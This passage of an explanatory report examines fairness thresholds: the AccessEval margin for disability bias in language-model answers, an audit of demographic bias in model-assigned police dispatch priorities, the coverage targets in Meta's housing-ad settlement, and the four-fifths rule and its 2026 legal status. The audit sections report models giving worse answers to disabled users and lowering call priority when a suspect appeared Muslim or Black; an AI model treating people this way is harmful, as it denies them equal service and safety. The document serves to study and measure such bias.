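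Equal selection rates can also conceal careless decisions. Fairlearn's developers cite a textbook example of a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company would meet a limit on the difference in selection rates, but a tester with a reliable record of who was qualified could detect the problem by comparing error rates.

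The result also depends on whether the tester compares groups overall or within smaller units. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women. By department, the figures showed a bias against women in only four of 85 departments and against men in six. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. A tester who limited only the overall difference would therefore have blamed the university for a gap that most of its departments did not have. However, breaking results down leaves fewer cases in each comparison.

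Some gaps appear only when the tester uses different data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal underlying rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

### The reference group

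*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that any measure of inequality compares people with a reference point. The reference point might be the best-treated group, the average, or, in tests of language models, a prompt that names no group.

Suppose a model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 10% when the prompt names no group, 16% when it names group A, and 17% when it names group B. The groups are 1 point apart, but naming either one raises the estimate by at least 6 points. The model passes a 5-point limit on the difference between groups but fails a 5-point limit on the distance from neutral. If the estimates were instead 6% for A and 14% for B, each would be 4 points from neutral and the groups would be 8 points apart, so the model would fail the first limit and pass the second.

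Comparing each group with the best-treated one shows how much worse it fares, which is usually what matters to its members. An average is a weaker reference. If it is weighted by size, a group that makes up 90% of applicants is compared mostly with itself.

A neutral prompt, which names no group, can show that mentioning any group changes the answer. But it also contains less information than the other prompts, so the model may be responding to their extra detail instead of the group. Including both a neutral prompt and several named groups would separate these effects but require more prompts.

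### AccessEval and its 5% margin

Two recent studies compare answers with those given to a neutral version of the question, and they take opposite approaches to the margin. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, chose a number for the margin and tried to justify it. They tested whether 21 language models give worse answers when a question mentions a disability. They had a language model generate the questions and removed unsuitable ones by hand. The final set has 234 neutral questions, such as how to plan for an emergency fund, and 2,106 versions that mention a type of disability, nine for each neutral question. Two automatic tools measured the tone of the answers and how favourably they portrayed people, and a language model rated their quality out of 10.

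Panda and colleagues count an answer as worse if it scores at least 5% lower than the neutral answer. Their formula uses 5% of the neutral score, but they write "5 percentage points" in the text. If the neutral answer scores 8 out of 10, the formula requires a drop of 0.4, while 5 percentage points of the 10-point scale would be 0.5. By the judge's scores, the share of worse answers ranged from 23% for Phi-3.5-mini to 57% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

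To choose the margin, they tried four values on one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Margin | Answers counted as worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 58% | below 0.01 |
| 10% | 30% | below 0.001 |
| 20% | 12% | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. Panda and colleagues chose 5% because it gave a statistically significant result and, in their view, caught meaningful drops that a higher margin might miss. The p-values rule out only the 1% margin, and by that criterion 10% and 20% are even better than 5%. Nothing in the experiment shows that users would notice a 5% drop or be harmed by it. Panda and colleagues also applied the 5% margin to 20 other models and to two other kinds of score without repeating the comparison.

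The figures may be unreliable. The main results give 45%, not 58%, as the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were worse by the judge's scores at the 5% margin. The sample reviews in the judge's instructions use whole-number scores. If the judge had done the same, the smallest drop would have been one point, which is at least 10% of any score up to 10. Margins of 1%, 5% and 10% would then have counted the same answers. The counts in the table are very different, so either the judge gave fractional scores or the counts came from another calculation.

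The comparison with neutral answers is also somewhat uneven because the judge received different instructions for the two kinds of answer. For questions about disability, it had to check for practical, disability-specific accommodations, and the sample review gave 7 out of 10. For neutral questions, the sample review gave 8. That one-point gap is more than twice the 5% margin and may have influenced the judge. Human reviewers largely agreed with the judge, but they used the same instructions as the judge.

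Counting only drops can also mislead, because nearly half of the answers could score lower than their neutral versions by chance, even if mentioning a disability made no difference. For tone, between 50% and 62% of each model's answers were worse, which is much less alarming compared with a baseline near 50% than with zero.

Panda and colleagues do have better evidence that the problem is real. The judge gave all 21 models significantly lower average scores on disability questions. Some mistakes were obvious, such as Llama-3.1-8B recommending captions and sign-language interpreters for film-makers with impaired vision. This supports the claim that the models serve disabled users worse, but not the choice of 5% as the point at which a difference becomes unacceptable.

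### Emergency dispatch without a margin

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set no maximum difference between groups in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked them to assign one of five priority levels, from 1 for no police response to 5 for an immediate specialised response. They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts, five each about religious appearance, gender and race, and tested each version 30 times per model in each language, English and Mandarin, for 19,800 answers in total.

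For each pair, they subtracted the average priority of one version from that of the other, then tested whether the result differed significantly from zero. They call this result "bias delta". It is a measured difference, unlike the permitted difference in LangBiTe.

The average difference, ignoring its direction, was 0.015 levels when a call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and 0.207 when the danger was unclear. Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the average priority of a call about a bag left in the subway by 0.385 levels in English, but lowered that of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. These two differences would mostly cancel out in a simple average, so Guey and colleagues ignored the sign when they compared categories. The averages were 0.193 for religious appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race.

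A test against zero can detect a difference between groups, but it can't establish whether the difference is small enough to accept. For a call in English about a bruised neighbour, the models gave women a priority 0.091 levels higher than men (p = 0.001), equivalent to moving about one call in eleven up by one level. A police agency can't judge from the p-value whether this difference is tolerable. The p-value may also overstate the evidence, because the 30 runs repeated ten phrasings three times each at a temperature of zero, so they were not independent observations.

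A borrowed 5% margin would be ambiguous on a scale from 1 to 5. It could mean 0.20 levels, which is 5% of the distance between the ends of the scale, or 0.25 levels, which is 5% of the top score. When a caller reported being followed home by a man, describing him as Black lowered the average priority by 0.220 levels in English, which would fail the 0.20 limit but pass the 0.25 limit.

The verdict would also depend on whether the limit applied to individual combinations or to averages. Guey and colleagues report differences of at least half a level in 34 of 330 combinations of model, transcript pair and language. If the limit were half a level for each combination, those 34 would fail. If it applied to each model's average, all eleven models would pass, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority of the monument call by 1.667 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin when the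 man appeared to be Muslim. An average is a poor basis for passing a model on calls that might involve real danger.

The comparisons limit what can be concluded from the differences. For religion and race, Guey and colleagues compared the named group with a transcript that omitted the detail. They did not test a white suspect, so the lower priority for a Black suspect might reflect race or the presence of any description. For gender, they compared women with men without a neutral version, so a gap could mean that the models gave women too much priority or men too little.

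Guey and colleagues avoid an arbitrary number by setting no margin, but an agency that wants to use their method to accept or reject a model still has to choose one. Fractions of a level are an awkward unit for this margin because the steps between levels have different consequences. Moving from level 1 to level 2 can decide whether the police respond at all, while moving from level 3 to level 4 changes an urgent response into an immediate one, yet the average counts both as one level. An agency could instead limit the share of calls in which a demographic detail changes whether officers go out, or delays them by more than a stated number of minutes.

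## Using both thresholds together: the Meta housing advertisement settlement

A police agency that limits the share of calls delayed by more than a stated number of minutes has to choose two numbers. The minutes decide whether each call passes, and the share decides how many calls must pass. This is a nested rule, with a spread threshold *d* inside a pass-rate threshold *t*:

an item passes if its spread ≤ *d*

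the system passes if (items that pass ÷ all items) ≥ *t*

LangBiTe works this way for templates with numerical answers, where delta is *d* and tolerance is *t*.

Neither the required pass rate nor the limit on the gap between groups means much without the other. Suppose ten advertisements have gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 30 percentage points. Four are within 5 points and nine are within 15, so they meet both a rule that 40% must be within 5 points and a rule that 90% must be within 15. The wider limit in the second rule offsets the higher pass rate that makes it sound much stricter. A company negotiating such a rule could therefore agree to a higher pass rate in exchange for a wider limit and give up nothing. Setting a required pass rate at two or more limits makes this harder.

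### The settlement

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Advertisers specify who may see an advertisement (the eligible audience), and Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see it (the actual audience). According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that these algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build a system to bring the actual audience for housing advertisements closer to the eligible audience.

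The parties agreed on the thresholds in January 2023. The Justice Department announced that, by the end of that year, Meta had to keep the gap between the two audiences within 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. The parties call these shares "coverage". They chose Guidehouse, a consulting firm, to check Meta's figures every four months.

The two published targets are among eight in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of a series of reports with that title. The report gives targets for sex and for race, each with two limits (5% and 10%) and two minimum numbers of impressions, or displays of an advertisement. The 91.7% and 81.0% targets apply to advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. For all advertisements with at least 300 impressions, the corresponding targets are 90.2% and 80.1%. Advertisements with fewer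 than 300 impressions have no target.

### Measuring the gap

Meta calls the gap "variance", which, as with LangBiTe's delta, does not mean the statistical variance. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one. Mathematicians call this the earth mover's distance, because it measures the work of reshaping one pile of earth into another. With separate groups, it is half the sum of the differences in share:

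gap = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. Each group's share of impressions differs from its share of the audience by 10 percentage points, so the gap is (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10%. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would close it.

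Race works the same way with four groups. In this invented case, the differences add up to 14 points, so the gap is 7%:

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 60% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| Actual share | 66% | 16% | 7% | 11% |
| Difference | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The advertisement misses the 5% limit but meets the 10% limit, even though Black users received 7% of the impressions instead of 12%, a loss of more than two fifths. The measure protects small groups least. If Black users made up 8% of the eligible audience and none of them saw the advertisement, the gap would be 8%, still within the 10% limit. A ratio would reveal this exclusion because it would be zero. It would also be stricter in the example with men and women, where men received 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs. The ratio between these is 0.67, well below the 0.8 required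 by the four-fifths rule. With a gap of 5%, the ratio would be 0.82, which passes.

Meta uses the eligible audience as the baseline for these comparisons and weights each member by the number of impressions they received in the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this baseline because Meta already restricts how advertisers can target housing advertisements, and because the ranking algorithms do not affect it. But an advertisement aimed at a mostly White area can have a gap of zero even if hardly any Black users see it.

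### Estimating race

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta does not record their race. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code (the American postcode) using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation. Suppose 40% of people with a user's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the user's ZIP code contains twice as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The ZIP code then doubles the odds that the user is Black, from 40 to 60 up to 80 to 60, which is a 57% chance.

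Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability exceeds 50%, so it would count this user as Black. A 60% cut-off would leave the user's race unknown and drop their impressions from the calculation. According to Guidehouse, cut-offs of 50% to 60% are common in finance, so either choice would be defensible.

The choice matters a great deal, though. In Guidehouse's test on synthetic data (invented users and advertisements), raising the cut-off from 50% to 60% reduced coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 12.9%. When Guidehouse repeated the comparison in October 2023 with new synthetic data, the same change increased coverage from 39.2% to 48.5%. The verdict depends on this third cut-off as well as the two in the nested rule, and nobody can tell in advance whether raising it will increase or reduce coverage.

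### Meta's results

Meta's Variance Reduction System works through the auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. As each housing advertisement accumulates impressions, the system measures the gap and adjusts the advertisement's bids to make it more or less likely to win the next auctions. Timmaraju and colleagues explain that the software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.

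The targets rose in three steps during 2023. In June 2023, Guidehouse reported that Meta had met all eight interim targets for the first period. For example, coverage for sex at the 10% limit was 87.6%, against a required 80.6%. Meta passed again in the second period. The final targets first applied in late 2023, and Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that Meta had met them, in one case by only 1.2 percentage points. Guidehouse found that the margins for race had widened by the summer of 2024.

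| Impressions, group and limit | Interim target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Sep–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more, sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 300 or more, sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| 300 or more, race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more, race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
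| Over 1,000, sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000, sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000, race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000, race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in these reports, but the match is weaker evidence than it sounds because Guidehouse applied the formula to impression counts that Meta supplied for each advertisement. Guidehouse checked Meta's methods on synthetic data but had no access to the underlying records. Imana and colleagues add that Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and that the reviewer ran no advertisements of its own.

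Imana and colleagues ran their own test. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs, the gap by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system brought the gap below 5% in 15 of them. These results make the system look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average delivery of the advertisements labelled as housing. The test is still independent evidence that the system changes who sees an advertisement.

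The numerical targets may have mattered as much as the technology. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in October 2023. The settlement set no targets for those advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled a hair-care advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of the users who saw it were Black. The figure was 55% to 60% under the employment and credit labels, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

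Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering advertisements up to August 2024. The page therefore doesn't show whether Meta met the targets in the final 22 months or what happened when the term ended. Meta had agreed to the targets only for that term, so unless the parties or the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet them, although it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act.

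### Advertisements near the limit

Meta adds random noise to its counts of impressions by race to protect users' privacy. In its first report, Guidehouse tested the effect by calculating coverage for its synthetic advertisements without noise, then having Meta process the same data 30 times with noise. Coverage fell from 54.2% to an average of 32.9% at the 5% limit, and from 96.0% to 85.3% at the 10% limit. The synthetic users had seen the same advertisements in every run, so the drop came entirely from the noise.

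Guidehouse attributes the large drop at 5% to bunching. About 31% of the advertisements had a gap within one percentage point of the limit, so a small error could turn a pass into a fail. The drop also depended on the amount of noise. In the October 2023 test, Guidehouse found even more advertisements within a point of the limit, 44%, but noise reduced coverage only from 39.2% to 36.6%. The noise was much weaker in that test, probably because the new data contained far more users. No advertisement's measured gap varied by more than about 2 points, whereas in the first test one advertisement's gap ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs.

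A rough formula combines the two causes:

change in coverage ≈ share of items per point near the limit × shift in the measured gap

In the first test, 31% of advertisements lay in a band two points wide, or 15.5% per point, and noise raised the average gap by 1.7 points. The formula predicts a drop of 26 points, and the actual drop was 21. In the second test, the band held 22% of advertisements per point and the average gap rose by 0.1 points. The formula predicts a drop of about 2 points, and the actual drop was 2.6.

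The same reasoning applies to any nested rule. When many items lie near the spread threshold, a small change in the limit or the measurement method can move the pass rate by tens of percentage points without any change in how the system treats people. A tester can check for this by recalculating the pass rate at slightly different limits. In Guidehouse's first set of data, coverage at a 6% limit would have been about 31 percentage points higher than at a 4% limit. A pass rate this sensitive to the limit is weak evidence unless it exceeds its target by a wide margin.

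In the data for May to August 2023, Guidehouse also found more real advertisements just below each limit than just above it. Random noise would therefore push more advertisements out of compliance than into it, so Meta's true coverage was probably a little higher than reported. One would also expect bunching just below a limit if engineers had tuned a system to meet that limit, though Guidehouse does not suggest this. In its later reports, Guidehouse notes that noise could raise coverage if more advertisements lay just above the limits, or if many had few impressions.

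Another source of error favoured Meta, which measures the eligible audience from a sample of several thousand users. In the October 2023 test, Guidehouse found that sampling raised coverage by race from 39.2% to 43.6% at the 5% limit and from 74.5% to 78.6% at the 10% limit. These increases of about 4 points are larger than any margin by which Meta met its race targets in late 2023. Passing by 1.2 points on this measure is therefore weak evidence that coverage of the full audience would also have met the target. The increases do not show that Meta failed, because the agreement specifies sampling and results may differ for real advertisements.

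### The advertisements outside the limit

The final targets let up to 8.3% of Meta's larger housing advertisements exceed the 10% limit by sex, and up to 19.0% exceed it by race. If no advertisement exceeded both limits, up to 27.3% could exceed one. The rule places no further conditions on these advertisements.

The exempted advertisements could be the largest ones, because an advertisement with 1,001 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Imana and colleagues illustrated the problem with about 33,000 American political advertisements from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, so a platform could exempt all of those and still reach 81% coverage. Exempting a random 19% would leave out only about 19% of impressions.

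This case is hypothetical, and Imana and colleagues do not accuse Meta of exempting large advertisers. Guidehouse's figures are mild evidence against such an exemption, because coverage in every period in the table was higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group. But that category starts at 1,000 impressions, so we can infer little from it about advertisements with a million.

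The gaps outside the limit could also be any size. An advertisement that misses the limit by one point and one that no Black user sees each count as one failure. Guidehouse's chart of the gaps in mid-2023 leaves out advertisements with gaps above 20%, so readers cannot tell how large the worst gaps were.

The rule also doesn't account for which group loses out, because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. The advertisements outside the limit could all disadvantage the same group, and so could those inside it. If every housing advertisement gave Black users 9 points less than their eligible share and White users 9 points more, coverage at the 10% limit would be 100%.

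Even a gap of zero can hide unequal access, because Meta counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Each group receives 100 impressions, so the gap is zero if men and women are equally represented in the eligible audience.

A platform can also close the gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people. In the paired tests, switching the system on reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.0%. For the hair-care advertisement, both groups were worse off in four of six comparisons. When Imana and colleagues instead split the same budget equally among Black and White men and women, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

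Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of impressions and setting separate coverage targets for small and large advertisements. Two further conditions would address the remaining weaknesses. A maximum gap for each advertisement would rule out the most extreme cases, and a limit on each group's total shortfall across all advertisements would show whether the same group kept losing out.

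## Numerical thresholds in law and regulation

The targets in the Meta settlement bound one company for a fixed term. Anti-discrimination laws apply much more widely, but few set a numerical threshold. The four-fifths rule comes closest to doing so, although it has never been a law. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice. The Guidelines explain how these agencies apply Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment.

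### The four-fifths rule

An employer first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who are hired or promoted. It then divides each rate by that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67 ÷ 90, or 0.74. To reach 0.8, the employer would have needed to select 72% of the Black applicants.

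An employer with a low ratio has to validate its selection procedure by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. If the ratio is above 0.8, the agencies generally don't ask for this evidence. The rule is therefore a screen for further inquiry, and an employer with a ratio of 0.74 may still have a lawful test.

Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 might not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. When there are too few applicants to judge, the agencies can look at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere.

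The agencies illustrated the small-sample exception in questions and answers published in 1979. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants. The agencies said that they would not ask for validation on so little evidence.

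Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies usually don't examine the separate stages of a hiring process that has no adverse impact overall. The Supreme Court rejected this as a defence to a lawsuit in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written test as the first stage of a promotion process, and 54% of Black candidates passed it, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the success of other Black candidates did not help them. The same objection applies to pooled pass rates.

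### Statistical significance in court

Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for a practice that has a "disparate impact", meaning that it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and have less disparate impact.

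Numbers matter mainly at the first step. Courts generally look at whether the gap between groups is statistically significant, and have declined to treat 0.8 as the test. Raghavan and Kim report that courts use standard tests with cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case on jury selection, the Supreme Court observed that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations in a large sample would make chance a suspect explanation.

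The two approaches gave opposite answers in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with about 0.3% of those on white officers and cadets. The pass rates were therefore 98.7% and 99.7%:

98.7 ÷ 99.7 = 0.99

This ratio is far above 0.8, so the four-fifths rule would not have prompted any inquiry. But the department had run thousands of tests, and chance would almost never produce a gap of a full percentage point across that many. The appeals court held that the officers had established a disparate impact, so the city had to justify the test. The gap was also large for the officers, since Black officers were more than four times as likely to test positive and risk their jobs.

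When the two tests disagree on a small group of applicants, it is usually because the selection rates fail the four-fifths rule but the difference is not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The smaller firm selects three men and two women, and a standard test gives a p-value of 1, meaning that the data contain no evidence of a difference. Raghavan and Kim rightly call the disparity at the larger firm clearly more meaningful, but its p-value is still about 0.10, too high for a 5% cut-off. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the p-value would be below one in a million.

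Statistical significance is also inadequate as a complete test. An employer with enough applicants can fail because of a difference too small to matter, and a small employer can treat one group much worse without producing enough data to show it. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts have no fixed formula and consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance. Some use the four-fifths ratio to judge whether a statistically significant gap is also large enough to matter, which is probably the most sensible use for it.

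### Where 80% came from

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% figure, but they cite a recollection of the meeting at which a group chose it. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%, so the group settled on the middle. The group would have preferred a proper statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not be expected to carry one out. Staff could apply a simple ratio first, then apply significance tests only to employers who failed it.

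The federal agencies had similar reasons to want a simple screen. By one estimate, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year in 1978, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, stressed the need to sort them. An investigator could calculate a ratio in seconds from four numbers. Employers could do the same before anyone complained, and those with a ratio of at least 0.8 could reasonably expect the agencies to leave them alone. This could save a small company the cost of a validation study.

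The difficulty of running a significance test is a much weaker argument for a fixed ratio now that any spreadsheet can run one. But a fixed ratio is still more predictable, and so easier for a company to plan around, because it doesn't depend on the number of applicants. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 0.9 however many people apply. Under a significance test, the same difference would raise no concern with 100 applicants in each group but would be highly significant with 10,000.

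### Criticisms of the rule

In *An Analysis of the EEOC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979), Irwin Greenberg treated the rule as a statistical test and examined how often chance leads to errors in each direction. The approximate results below show how high these error rates can be. The first column of results is for an employer whose procedure would select 30% of each group in the long run. The second is for one whose procedure would select 30% of one group and 21% of the other, a true ratio of 0.7.

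| Applicants in each group | Equal employer fails (false fail) | Unequal employer passes (false pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 45% | About 30% |
| 100 | About 30% | About 30% |
| 500 | About 2% | About 11% |

With 100 applicants in each group, the rule misjudges each employer about three times in ten. The exception for small samples corrects most false fails, because the agencies can disregard a difference that isn't statistically significant. It does little about false passes. When an employer has few applicants, a gap small enough to pass the 0.8 threshold is rarely statistically significant, so neither test detects the problem.

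A widely cited 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues adopted the four-fifths rule, defining a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the ratio of two groups' selection rates is 0.8 or less. Popular fairness toolkits then included this ratio under the same name. Watkins and Chen argue that one early step in a legal analysis is now treated as the whole analysis, so a developer may believe that using the software has settled a legal question that it barely addresses.

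The software definition leaves out the Guidelines' exceptions for small samples and unusual applicant pools. It also compares a designated minority with a designated majority, whereas the Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 50% of the majority and 80% of the minority, the Guidelines give a ratio of 0.63 and treat it as evidence of adverse impact against the majority. The software definition gives a ratio of 1.6, which passes.

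A ratio also can't determine who belongs in the comparison. Watkins and Chen give the example of women hired as firefighters in Brooklyn. A lawyer might compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City, where the applicants come from, and courts have rejected some claims because the comparison was too broad. The next steps are the employer's justification and the search for alternatives, and a toolkit has no data on either. Other areas of law may not use the ratio. The federal rules on fair lending, for example, don't mention it, so a bank can't rely on a score of 0.85 for its loan software.

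Raghavan and Kim are most concerned about developers applying the rule while they build a model. A court uses statistics to look back at what an employer's practice did to real applicants, whereas a developer can instruct the software to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Other developers test a finished model, remove the data that contribute most to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The ratio is then no longer independent evidence about the model, because the developer has chosen the model for its ratio.

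Many hiring tools give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. Suppose 45% of men and 40% of women score above 60, but 20% of men and 10% of women score above 80. With a cut-off of 60, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.89. If the employer then interviews the highest scorers first, women will be at a disadvantage that the ratio does not show. An employer could choose 60 just to pass a test based on this ratio.

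Raghavan and Kim argue that a developer has information a court may lack, such as outcomes for people in the training data, and can check whether the model predicts equally well for each group. They don't conclude that developers should ignore selection rates. Industrial psychologists have long weighed the ratio of selection rates against other evidence before approving a test. Automatic optimisation removes that judgment, and the developer may never learn which other models were available or why the gap in selection rates arose.

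### The Guidelines in 2026

The four-fifths rule is losing its official backing for reasons that have little to do with statistics. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional.

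The opinion argues that the US Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will adjust their decisions by race to avoid being sued. On this view, the government may not push employers to do what it could not do itself. The opinion relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates, so the ratios to the white pass rate were 0.54 and 0.34. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that doing so was unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for thinking it would lose such a claim.

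The Office of Legal Counsel does not call for an end to all disparate-impact claims. It reads Title VII as allowing them only where the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination, and sets three limits:

- The employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related.
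- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and not some other practice or outside factor.
- The person suing must also prove that an alternative would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking its cost into account.

The opinion mainly targets the validation that a low ratio triggers, for which it counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study. It does not discuss the 0.8 ratio itself. But if nearly every job test is presumed lawful, a ratio of 0.74 has little effect, because the employer no longer needs a validation study to answer it. The opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who rebuilds a hiring model until it reaches 0.8 could be breaking the law. Raghavan and Kim object to the same behaviour because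 it can hide unfairness to the groups the rule was meant to protect.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion may not persuade judges. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the facts of that case suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Congress also wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), advises that employers can still be liable because the opinion does not have the force of law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their hiring tools.

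The Office of Personnel Management, which took over the Civil Service Commission's role in federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that selection procedures be job-related and professionally developed. NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, gives 31 July as the effective date. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the department's copy of the Guidelines, which applied to federal contractors, from 26 October 2026. The department says that its rule doesn't affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

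The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, but cautions that such dates often slip. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, remain in place until a final rule takes effect. A separate proposal, which must first go through public comment, covers the duty to keep selection records by race and sex.

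Rescission would not change Title VII, and applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. National Law Review points out that employers would also lose an accepted method of defending a test, which the Guidelines gave them. Courts may keep using the validation principles because these reflect decades of professional practice. The 0.8 ratio already had less influence in court. It was mainly useful as a signal of when federal agencies would intervene, and it would lose that use if they no longer intervened.

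### New York City: published ratios and no pass mark

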